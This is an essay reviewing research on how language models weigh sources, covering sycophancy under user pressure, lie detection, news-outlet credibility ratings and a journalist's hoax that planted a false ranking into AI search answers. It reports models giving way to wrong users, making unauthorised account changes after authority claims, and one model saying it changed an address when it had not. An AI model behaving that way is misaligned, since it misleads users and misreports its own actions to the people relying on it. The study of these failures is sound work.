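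Not all the models withdrew trust from the right partner. After an early mistake by the scripted teammate, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at that teammate, compared with 7% when it had no history. The two larger Claude models kept their checks spread across the team. The timing of mistakes also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at a teammate who had failed twice in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were far apart, even though one of them was more recent. Chen suggests that the models carry a brief account of each partner from game to game, and that failures close together make that account clearer.

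The scripted teammate made mistakes but had no reason to mislead anyone. This matters because a lie casts more doubt on a speaker's other claims than a mistake does, and a model that only counted errors would treat the two alike.

Models seem to find it easier to recognise an unreliable partner than to decide what to do about one. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the most reliable of four peers from their past answers more than 85% of the time, even on very hard science questions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested the decisions that should follow by giving seven models 324 scenarios in which a partner might fail and the model could rely on the partner, check the work or offer help, at stated costs. Each scenario gave the odds, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each of three stages.

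GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 81%, GPT-6 Luna in 75% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 62%. The weaker models usually changed their behaviour in the right direction but were often too cautious. In one case, the cheapest policy was to keep an ordinary contract after the partner succeeded and switch to performance-based pay after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet instead chose performance-based pay after a success and a still more protective contract after a failure. In another set of 32 scenarios, no check was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet bought a check in 29 of them. These scenarios mostly test reliability and cost, so they show little about whether a model would treat a partner with a hidden commission differently.

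Models also differ in how strongly they respond when a prompt states how reliable a source is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a source suggested wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. A Gemma model followed them 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it described the source as 90% reliable. For a Claude model, the figures were 2.6% and 20.3%. Both changes are in the right direction, and following the source is not necessarily gullible, since a stated reliability of 90% is a reason to follow it.

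At the bottom of the scale, some models make a clearer mistake. Suppose that a source picks one of four answers, is right with probability q, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The likelihood ratio for its answer against any particular alternative is:

q / [(1 − q) / 3]

At 25% reliability this equals 1, so the source's answer should not change what a listener believes. At 0% it equals 0, so a listener should rule the answer out. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models shifted towards the suggested answer in both cases. The shift may be too small to change the final answer, which would explain why Gemma so rarely followed the source with 20% reliability in the other test. But the shift suggests that merely mentioning an answer makes these models favour it, whatever the prompt says about the source.

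A listener must also judge each speaker separately. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed instructions from two speakers in turn, one of whom expected the listener to fill in missing details. A GPT model adjusted to the change of speaker much as people did, while a Claude model hardly distinguished between the two. A Gemini model carried its mistrust of one speaker over to the next, as a buyer might disbelieve an honest seller after dealing with a dishonest one.

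Learning afterwards whether a claim was true seems to help more than a general warning. In one game from *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged reports from other participants. Telling one model that the reports were not always accurate lowered its trust only from 0.83 to 0.77. When a model could see after each round whether the report had been true, it began by withholding trust and then updated in the same way for every reporter, though other models responded differently. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people came to trust an accurate AI assistant 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time, but only when they received feedback on its accuracy. Buyers often get such feedback late, since the vacuum cleaner may take a year to break down, and a model that recommended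 it may never get that feedback.

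## Can models tell an honest speaker from a misleading one?

A model that discounts praise from a paid seller may still give in when someone contradicts it. Suppose a model tells a buyer that a vacuum cleaner's filter lasts six months, and the buyer replies, "That's wrong, it lasts a year." The buyer may have read the manual or misremembered it, or may really be a seller who wants the machine to sound cheap to run. A model that tracks truth should change its answer if the challenge is correct and keep it if not.

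### Why the rate of giving way is a poor measure

Many studies of this behaviour report only how often a model abandons a correct answer. By that measure, a model that never changes its answer scores perfectly, even though nobody can correct it. A fairer test also challenges the model when its first answer is wrong. H is the share of correct challenges the model accepts, and F is the share of incorrect challenges it accepts.

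Signal detection theory assumes that each challenge convinces the listener to some degree that the speaker is right, and that the listener gives way when this conviction passes a threshold. Discrimination, d′ = z(H) − z(F), is the distance between the average convictions for correct and incorrect challenges. The bias, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, so it is negative for a listener who gives way easily.

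Suppose one model accepts 80% of correct challenges and 30% of incorrect ones. Its d′ is 0.842 + 0.524, or about 1.37, and its c is about −0.16. Another model accepts 50% and 10%, so its d′ is about 1.28 and its c is 0.64. The second model abandons correct answers a third as often, but it is no better at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. It accepts fewer of both.

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the first model is more useful when over 40% of users' challenges are correct, because it ends up with more right answers. When fewer are correct, the second model is more useful.

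### Users who are right and users who are wrong

Basta and colleagues tested seven models in this way. They asked each model roughly 1,860 questions on subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept only those it answered the same way four times. A scripted user then argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user might simply disagree, claim expertise, repeat the answer up to five times or cite a textbook. As a control, the user sometimes only asked the model to double-check.

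| Model | Kind of pressure | Gave way to a wrong user | Gave way to a right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | Disagreement | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | Citation | 14% | 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Disagreement | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Citation | 78% | 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Disagreement | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 |
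| DeepSeek V3.2 | Citation | 97% | 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |

Only the two GPT-6 models distinguished well between users who were right and users who were wrong, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 under every kind of pressure. DeepSeek and the three Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in to the user in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, and these rates are too close to 100% for a reliable d′. When asked to double-check, it changed only 4% of its correct answers, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it gave in.

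Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling when the user was right. The user named a textbook without reporting its contents, so the models had nothing to check. The decline is more striking because the textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised the real titles should have done better with citations than without them.

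Stronger wording had little effect. The GPT-6 models gave way less often when the user was more forceful, and the first challenge was nearly always the most effective. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports instead that more aggressive challenges made a model more likely to agree. But its 11 challenges also differed in kind, since some cited an expert or a textbook, for example, while others were bare questions. Basta and colleagues varied the strength of one kind of pressure at a time.

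Users who were right and users who were wrong used the same sentences, apart from the textbook titles, so the GPT-6 models could not tell them apart by their manner or stated credentials. The models must have relied on reconsidering the question, or on being less sure of the answers they had got wrong. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also found that models give way more often when their first answer was wrong, and that written reasoning protects correct answers more than incorrect ones. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, this is vigilance towards the content rather than the source. The GPT-6 results therefore show that a model can separate true claims from false ones without knowing why they are made, at least on questions it can work out for itself.

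The d′ values come from different questions for right and wrong users, and from a different selection of questions for some models, so small differences between models mean little.

### Answers and actions

A model may say "you're right" without acting on the claim. Basta and colleagues also had the models play a customer-support agent who was allowed to change an account's email address only after a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five models, including Llama and DeepSeek, never changed the address without confirmation in 960 conversations each, and they accepted at least 98% of verified requests.

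The two smaller Ministral models did worse. The 3B model made unauthorised changes in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of these followed a claim of authority. The 8B model refused half of the verified requests and, in a fifth of cases, said it had changed the address when it hadn't.

The support task was much easier because the system message determined the correct action and the policy required the model to trust that message. Llama's contrasting results therefore do not show that it still held its original beliefs when it agreed with users. Models that can't judge an unsupported claim may still be safe when they have a reliable way to check it.

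### Asking for evidence

Basta and colleagues also told three models to re-check an answer when a user insisted, claimed status or appealed to popularity, but to change it only for an argument or fact that held up. When users claimed authority, this instruction cut GPT-6 Luna's acceptance of incorrect challenges from 7% to 1%, but also cut its acceptance of correct ones from 61% to 32%. Its ability to tell correct challenges from incorrect ones (d′) hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.86, while its bias against accepting challenges (c) rose from 0.60 to 1.40. The instruction would leave GPT-6 Luna with fewer right answers whenever more than about 17% of challenges were correct.

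Llama improved more. When users claimed authority, the instruction reduced the share of incorrect challenges it accepted from 97% to 11%, but also reduced the share of correct challenges it accepted from 99% to 38%. However, Llama distinguished correct from incorrect challenges about as well with a single sentence warning it not to simply agree with the user (d′ = 0.98) as with the longer instruction (d′ = 0.93). The longer instruction was clearly better only when users gave citations. When users claimed authority, Ministral 3B accepted incorrect challenges more often with the longer instruction than without it.

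### Where sycophancy comes from

Researchers call a model's excessive agreement with its user "sycophancy". The usual explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work in which sycophancy sometimes increased after such training. Another possible explanation is that models accept false claims because they can't identify the user's intent.

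Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for a third explanation. On their account, models revise their answers in response to any information in the prompt, which is usually helpful, and sycophancy occurs when they give the user's word too much weight. The researchers tested two OpenAI models (the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models could answer correctly, adding a sentence that endorsed a wrong option. The models followed the sentence more often when it came from the user than from a friend or stranger, and far more often still when it came from a professor, a textbook or another credible source. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

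The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. They used a separate task to check whether the models understood and could use this information. The user's mistaken belief swayed the models by about the same amount in both cases. This result counts against the idea that models agree with users deliberately to win their approval. It does not rule out a trained habit of agreeing, which might persist even when the user won't see the answer.

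The model that adopted fewer suggestions from users also adopted fewer from credible sources. In a comparison in which half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. On a test that measured only this, Opus 5 would look much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

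Sycophancy and accepting corrections from credible sources also depend on some of the same weights, but only some. Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and set them to zero. They did the same for a Qwen model. Both models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less willing to accept corrections from credible sources. When the researchers instead selected weights using only examples about credible sources, about a third were the same as in the original selection. This was well below the 70% to 85% overlap they found when they repeated the original selection with different examples.

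Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the point in training at which sycophancy appears. They compared 13 open models from five lineages, before and after post-training. They measured how strongly a model preferred its own answer to the one the user suggested, and how much of that lead the suggestion removed:

push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

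A model adopts the user's suggestion only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original answer's lead over it. Post-training made that lead roughly two to twenty times larger, so a released model can change its answer less often than its pretrained version while giving the user's claim just as much weight.

Models that had only been pretrained already shifted their answers toward claims in the prompt, and they shifted more when the speaker was a professor than when it was a stranger described as nearly always wrong. So they had learned something about speakers' credibility by predicting text. But much of the shift did not depend on anyone's credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B.

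The tendency to give way in conversation appeared after pretraining. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative answer, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers, and the released Llama and Mistral models gave up nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up firmly held answers less readily. Qwen2.5 showed that pattern, giving up only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

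Human ratings cannot be the only cause of this compliance. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest after the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences then reduced it. In OLMo 2, however, it grew at every stage. These were mostly small models answering with a single letter, so models that reason before they answer may behave differently.

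Failing to understand the user's motives seems to explain little of this. Even someone who understood people perfectly couldn't tell from "I think the answer is B" whether B was right. The model gives the remark too much weight, acting as though users were much more likely to say it when B is right than when B is wrong. But the users in these tests had no visible reason to mislead anyone, so the tests don't show whether a model would resist a user who plainly did.

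Flattery may have a different cause from deference on factual questions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that models endorsed users' actions 47% more than people did. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that this kind of sycophancy shares a mechanism with factual deference. A trained tendency to please is a more natural explanation for models approving of a user's behavior than for models accepting a fact the user has misremembered.

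### Judging whether people are lying

In lie-detection experiments, a model judges strangers' statements, usually without independent knowledge of what happened. The results resemble those for people, who do little better than guessing. Markowitz and Hancock (2024), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that early models judged 67% to 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people.

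Later results vary with the setting. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash. When people described their feelings about friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time. When people denied cheating under questioning, it judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) reports that in one of the studies the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

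The first of those figures is less impressive than it sounds, because the model accepted 19.5% of true statements and 14.2% of lies. That gives a d′ of about 0.21, almost the same as for people.

| Judge and material | Truths accepted | Lies accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, many studies | 61% | 53% | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, denials of cheating | 19.5% | 14.2% | 0.21 | 0.97 |
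| Claude 3.5 Haiku, hotel reviews | 74% | 57% | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| o3, hotel reviews | 74% | 25% | 1.32 | 0.02 |

A suspicious judge does especially badly when most speakers are honest. On a set of longer interviews, which people judge correctly over 70% of the time, Gemini's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of lies was realistically low.

Newer models did not do much better in Markowitz and Levine (2026), *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the honesty of 700 texts, which included hotel reviews, court statements, interviews and opinions about friends. Each prompt set out one of seven theories of deception, and half of the prompts also included passages from the relevant research. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6% of the time, and the research passages made no difference to their accuracy.

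The theories mainly changed how suspicious the models were. The models called 32.2% of statements true when given a theory that liars avoid details anyone could check, and 88.1% true when given one that people are mostly honest. Accuracy ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for judging statements when they had no useful evidence. Similarly, the instruction to demand evidence made GPT-6 Luna harder to persuade but no more discerning.

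OpenAI's reasoning model o3 is the clearest exception. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) asked eight models to judge 200 hotel reviews, half of them deceptive. With a prompt that raised the possibility of deception, o3 was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4.1 called 93% of the reviews true. Reasoning did not help every model, as DeepSeek R1 was right only 52.5% of the time with a neutral prompt. The reviews were published in 2011, so o3 may have seen some of them in training. Invented hotel reviews may also contain clues that other lies lack. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found no notable gain in accuracy from larger models across seven sets of texts.

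Barkett and colleagues suggest that a tendency to believe statements may be related to sycophancy. The link seems weak, because a model that believes a hotel review is agreeing with the reviewer, not the user. A general tendency to please people would also not explain why Gemini judged most of the people who denied cheating to be lying.

Telling a model more about the speaker's situation did not solve the problem. Markowitz and Levine's 2025 studies varied the background information and also told Gemini to judge as an FBI analyst or a first-year student. Cohen reports in *Can AI detect when a person is lying* that both changes made the model more or less suspicious but rarely more accurate. Knowing the motive is unlikely to help much with denials of cheating, because students who cheated and students who didn't both want the interviewer to believe them, like the murder defendant in Bond and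 colleagues' example.

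## How do models judge news outlets and web pages?

When someone asks an assistant for the best vacuum cleaner, it may search the web and find a newspaper's test, a manufacturer's blog and a site that hardly appears in its training text. It has to infer who wrote each page and who paid for it from the site's name, the page itself and anything it learned about the publisher in training. Most research on this uses news outlets, because professional raters have already scored thousands of them.

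### Agreement with professional raters

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. NewsGuard scores each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria and counts 60 or more as reliable (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*). Some criteria are about accuracy, such as whether the site repeatedly publishes false content. Three others are closer to motives: whether the site discloses its ownership and financing, whether it labels advertising clearly, and whether it reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest.

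The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, read the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and called each outlet reliable or unreliable. The prompt did not define either word. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but some did much worse on those it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 35%.

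Llama 4 Maverick therefore accepted 65% of the reliable outlets. Even if it also accepted 15% of the unreliable ones, the highest rate among the six models, its d′ would be about 1.4, far above the 0.2 that people achieve when judging whether strangers are lying. It could tell the two kinds of outlet apart fairly well, but it was too suspicious, with a c of at least 0.33.

The researchers also compared the models' ratings of 916 outlets with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service. Models were often over 90% accurate on outlets with high or low credibility. GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility outlets unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick called 77% unreliable, while Gemini was more evenly split. Medium-credibility outlets have no correct label when the only choices are "reliable" and "unreliable", so these figures mostly show how strict each model is.

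The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together, rather than to partisan preference. If so, a model can reject an honest outlet for using some of the same language as dishonest ones.

### Judging an outlet by its name

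The researchers then gave the models only each outlet's web address. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the outlets in a category and rarely puts other outlets in it. Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. The homepages had added little, so the models must have relied mostly on their training or on hints in the address.

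This counts against Hargadon's claim that a language model keeps no record of who has been honest. Models have at least a rough record of outlets' reputations, and they can use it when asked.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, tested how good that record is. In the paper's 2025 update, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1, based only on their names. All nine gave Reuters more than 0.9. Across the sites that every model rated, the average correlation with expert ratings was only 0.50, and no model exceeded 0.55. The models' ratings correlated much more closely with one another, at 0.79 on average.

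The models therefore share many of their mistakes, and combining their ratings would not help much. If n models each correlate with the experts at rₑ and with one another at rₘ, the correlation between their average rating and the experts' is:

r = √n × rₑ / √[1 + (n − 1) × rₘ]

For nine models with the correlations above, r is about 0.55. If their errors were independent, rₘ would be 0.25 and r about 0.87. A buyer who asks several assistants whether a review site is trustworthy may learn little more than by asking one.

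Yang and Menczer suspect that each model summarises descriptions of an outlet from its training text, and that the models agree because they trained on much of the same text. They warn that someone could exploit this by publishing fake reviews of news sources.

Models have less information about obscure sites. Larger models more often declined to rate them, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Declining is sensible in a test, but an assistant that finds an unfamiliar site in its search results still has to decide whether to use it.

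Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning outlets more generously than right-leaning ones. When prompted to identify as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets. When they were told to identify as an Independent, their ratings matched the experts' better than their default ratings did. These shifts fit Andreas's idea that models can represent different people's beliefs. They also mean that a model's default rating is not always the best it can give.

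These models date from 2024. A newer audit, *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), compared three open models with experts and with public opinion on 47 American and German outlets. The models agreed closely with the experts and less closely with the public. On American outlets, their judgements were closest to those of people on the centre-left. The agreement with experts was closer than in Yang and Menczer's audit, but this doesn't necessarily mean models have improved, because one of the three, Mixtral 8x7B, is older than most of the models Yang and Menczer tested, and the newer audit covered far fewer outlets.

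A single rating per outlet also hides differences in reliability between topics. A newspaper may report elections accurately and still praise bad vacuum cleaners because it earns a commission when readers buy them.

### Do models just react to words?

Loru and colleagues asked each model for keywords that explained its rating, and for the words on the homepage that decided it. The models gave terms such as "local news" and "evidence-based" for reliable outlets, and "misinformation", "deep state" and the names of politicians for unreliable ones. Keywords that only summarised a site's content were much the same for both groups, so the models weren't simply rejecting certain topics.

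The paper concludes that models "may rely on lexical associations" and statistical patterns instead of reasoning about context. Sapienza University's press release, *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*, drops the "may" and states that "LLMs are based on lexical associations, not critical reasoning".

The keywords are weak evidence for either version. The model wrote them because the prompt asked for them, so they show how it describes its judgement but may not show what produced it. A careful human rater might also write "misinformation" next to a site that publishes it. A better test would be to add phrases such as "deep state" to a reliable outlet's homepage, without changing the quality of its reporting, and see whether the rating fell.

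Models did nearly as well with only a web address as with a page to read, which also counts against the idea that they react to words on the page. They may instead associate an outlet's name with the words other people use about it, but that is roughly what it means to know an outlet's reputation.

Judging an article by its wording can also be reasonable. In *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*, a model checked articles for 19 signs of low credibility, and all 19 were more common in misinformation than in other articles. Such signs are evidence, but they will mislead a model when an honest outlet writes sensationally or a dishonest one writes soberly.

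Loru and colleagues also had 50 people and a system of agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, read a site's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, people gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini consistently ranked ownership transparency (whether a site declares who owns and funds it) in its top three, while people rarely chose it and often ranked it last.

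The model valued ownership transparency, the criterion closest to a speaker's incentives, more than people did, which is a difficulty for the argument from motives. However, ranking a criterion highly doesn't show that it affected the verdict. Openness about ownership also reveals little about whether to believe a site, since a manufacturer's blog about its own products is open about who owns it.

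On the 27 Italian-language sites that both groups could assess, the human participants' verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's, so they were not a good standard either. Gemini identified every unreliable site but did poorly on the reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the sites that people trusted. Because it rejected so many sites, this part of the study provides little evidence about how well it can tell reliable sites from unreliable ones.

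### Quattrociocchi's claim that models cannot represent truth

Walter Quattrociocchi, the computer scientist who led the study, draws a much broader conclusion from this and other experiments. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, published in Scientific American, he writes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place" and can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only "by analogy to prior linguistic patterns".

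The article says that people, unlike models, check a headline against what they know, consider the source's history and ask whether the event could have happened. But the people in the study gave weight to tone and style, and their verdicts were unrelated to the experts'. The article therefore draws a sharper distinction between people's judgment and models' reliance on correlations than the data support.

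Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, set out the argument more fully. They describe text generation as a random walk. At each step, the model has a context cₜ, the words so far, and draws the next word from a probability distribution:

wₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | cₜ)

They argue that nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, because the model samples both from the same distribution. A model's statements are true only when the statistics of language happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains its output. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but on this view they get no closer to truth.

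The formula is correct, but it describes only the model's inputs and outputs, not how the model computes the probabilities. Prakash and colleagues showed that Llama 3 70B gave a high probability to "coffee" in the story about Carla's cup by keeping track of which character had filled which container. One could also describe a doctor's written answers as draws from a distribution over words, given the patient's question, and that description could be accurate but leave out everything the doctor knows.

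A model may represent reliability even if it reaches its ratings in a different way from people. One person may judge a restaurant's kitchen by visiting it and another by reading inspection reports, and both can form a view accurate enough to act on. To find out whether a model represents reliability, researchers would have to examine and change its internal activations, but Loru and colleagues studied only what models wrote.

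The ratings do show that models have information about outlets' reliability, but not that they use it when they read a particular claim.

Some of the other contrasts that Quattrociocchi and colleagues draw between people and models depend on giving them different information. They suggest that a model reading a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark, because it can't hear the speaker's tone. But a person reading the same transcript can't hear it either. The researchers acknowledge that newer models are better at recognising sarcasm and emotion in text, but consider the improvement fragile.

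They also argue that letting a model consult documents makes it "more convincing rather than more knowing". That risk is real, but consulting documents can also make an answer depend on the facts. Suppose a regulator recalls a vacuum cleaner for catching fire. A model that relied only on its training might keep recommending the machine, while one that read the regulator's page could stop. In Nozick's terms, the second model would no longer accept that the machine is safe once that claim was false. How well this works depends on which pages the model finds and which of them it treats as reliable.

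### The hot-dog champion

In 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a false page could get into assistants' answers. He published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact, as he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

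Germain also found more serious cases, in which assistants had drawn on a company's fake study of a medical product and on sponsored articles about personal finance. He points out that a visitor to his website could see that he was praising himself and suspect bias, but people who read an AI answer often don't click through to its source.

The assistants that gave the hot-dog answer seem to have missed an obvious motive, but they may also have had no other source to use. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that hardly anyone searches for this topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate. Even an assistant that recognised Germain's motive would probably have found no better ranking.

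An assistant could still have given a better answer by saying that the only ranking it found was written by Germain, who put himself first. If he would have done so whether or not he was any good, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the article should hardly change anyone's opinion of his eating. The assistants had no better claim to report because there were no competing pages, but that doesn't explain why they reported this one without a warning.

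A second hoax helps separate the two explanations. Germain wrote an article about the best hula-hooping traffic police, using invented officers. He wasn't on the list, so the article didn't obviously promote him. During the interview, the presenter typed the topic into Google, and its AI Overview, the summary above the search results, described the feats of a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland. Two hoaxes are not much evidence, but the assistants' answers seem to have depended more on the absence of other pages on the topic than on whether the author was promoting himself.

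Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a page ranking herself first, but the assistant she tested still named Germain. Both writers had the same motive, so noticing it would not have helped the assistant choose between them. Germain thinks his version won because it had more support online, including blog posts and his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while saying it was false. If he is right, the system misread an article exposing the hoax as support for it, much as models absorb false claims from training documents that label them as false.

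A proper experiment would vary the author's stake and the competition separately. A researcher could publish the same ranking under the name of the person in first place or of someone who isn't on the list, and add a disagreeing page by a disinterested author in half the cases. A careful assistant would respond roughly like this:

| Author of the ranking | No other page | A disinterested page disagrees |
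|---|---|---|
| The person in first place | Warn that the only source is promoting itself | Follow the disinterested page |
| Someone with no stake | Report the ranking and name its only source | Weigh the two pages against each other |

If an assistant's answers differed between the columns but not between the rows, it would be responding to competition and ignoring motives.

### Companies that rank themselves first

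Questions about products usually have many competing sources, so they are a better test of whether assistants notice motives. Companies often publish lists of the best products in their field with their own at the top. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT used such a list in about 44% of cases when someone asked for the best of something. However, an assistant can cite a page without accepting its claims.

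Lily Ray, the search consultant who had told Germain about the problem, found signs that Google's answers do not simply repeat these rankings. Ray (2026), in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, suggests that Google now chooses which pages to cite separately from which brands to recommend. Ray later examined 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a company's self-ranking page, 83% did not recommend that company, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*.

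It could be sensible to use the page but ignore its first choice. A company's praise for itself is weak evidence, but the company has less reason to mislead readers about which of its rivals are worth considering. Similarly, a buyer can believe the seller who compares two machines and earns the same commission on both.

The 83% should be compared with a baseline, though. Suppose a list contains the company and ten rivals, as in Germain's description, and an answer recommends two of the eleven at random. Any given company would be left out 82% of the time. Companies that publish such lists may also be less well known than their rivals, so a model that favoured familiar names would leave them out without considering their motives. Rijo adds that Ray has a commercial interest in the subject, having spent much of 2026 working with companies that Google had penalised.

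### What Google changed

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* reports that Google had already withdrawn some AI summaries about liver conditions in January 2026, after the *Guardian* found that they put people at risk.

On 15 May 2026, Google changed its spam policy to count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google described the change as a clarification in its change log, according to PPC Land (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that Google says it was already enforcing these rules, so the new wording alone may not have changed any answers.

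The policy defines spam partly by its purpose, as techniques "used to deceive users or manipulate our Search systems", but Google's automated systems and human reviewers have to look for visible signs, such as hidden text, expired domains that once belonged to trusted organisations, and large numbers of pages that add nothing useful. Such a filter could remove a manufacturer's fake reviews before the model reads them. The buyer would then get a better answer even if the model had no information about manufacturers' motives. But the filter would probably miss a well-written review by someone the manufacturer had secretly paid.

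*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) describes a Cornell Tech paper on why it is also hard to stop manipulation at the source. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that in October, Google's John Mueller advised companies against low-effort tactics such as self-serving lists because Google's systems would eventually catch up with them. This implies that the systems had not yet done so.

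## Can reliability be judged without knowing motives?

Listeners can use evidence other than motives to judge how reliable a speaker's statements are. They can check the claim itself, look at the speaker's past accuracy, see whether other sources agree, or ask how well the claim fits what they already know. A spam filter can also remove a manufacturer's fake review without any information about why someone wrote it. These examples count against the argument from motives, which assumes that nobody can assess reliability without a representation of who is speaking and why.

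### Checking the claim itself

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. AI wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), without having to judge Alpöge's honesty.

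Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The communities applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena:

- The formal statement of the theorem matches what mathematicians mean by it.
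- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not a different one.
- The proof is valid.

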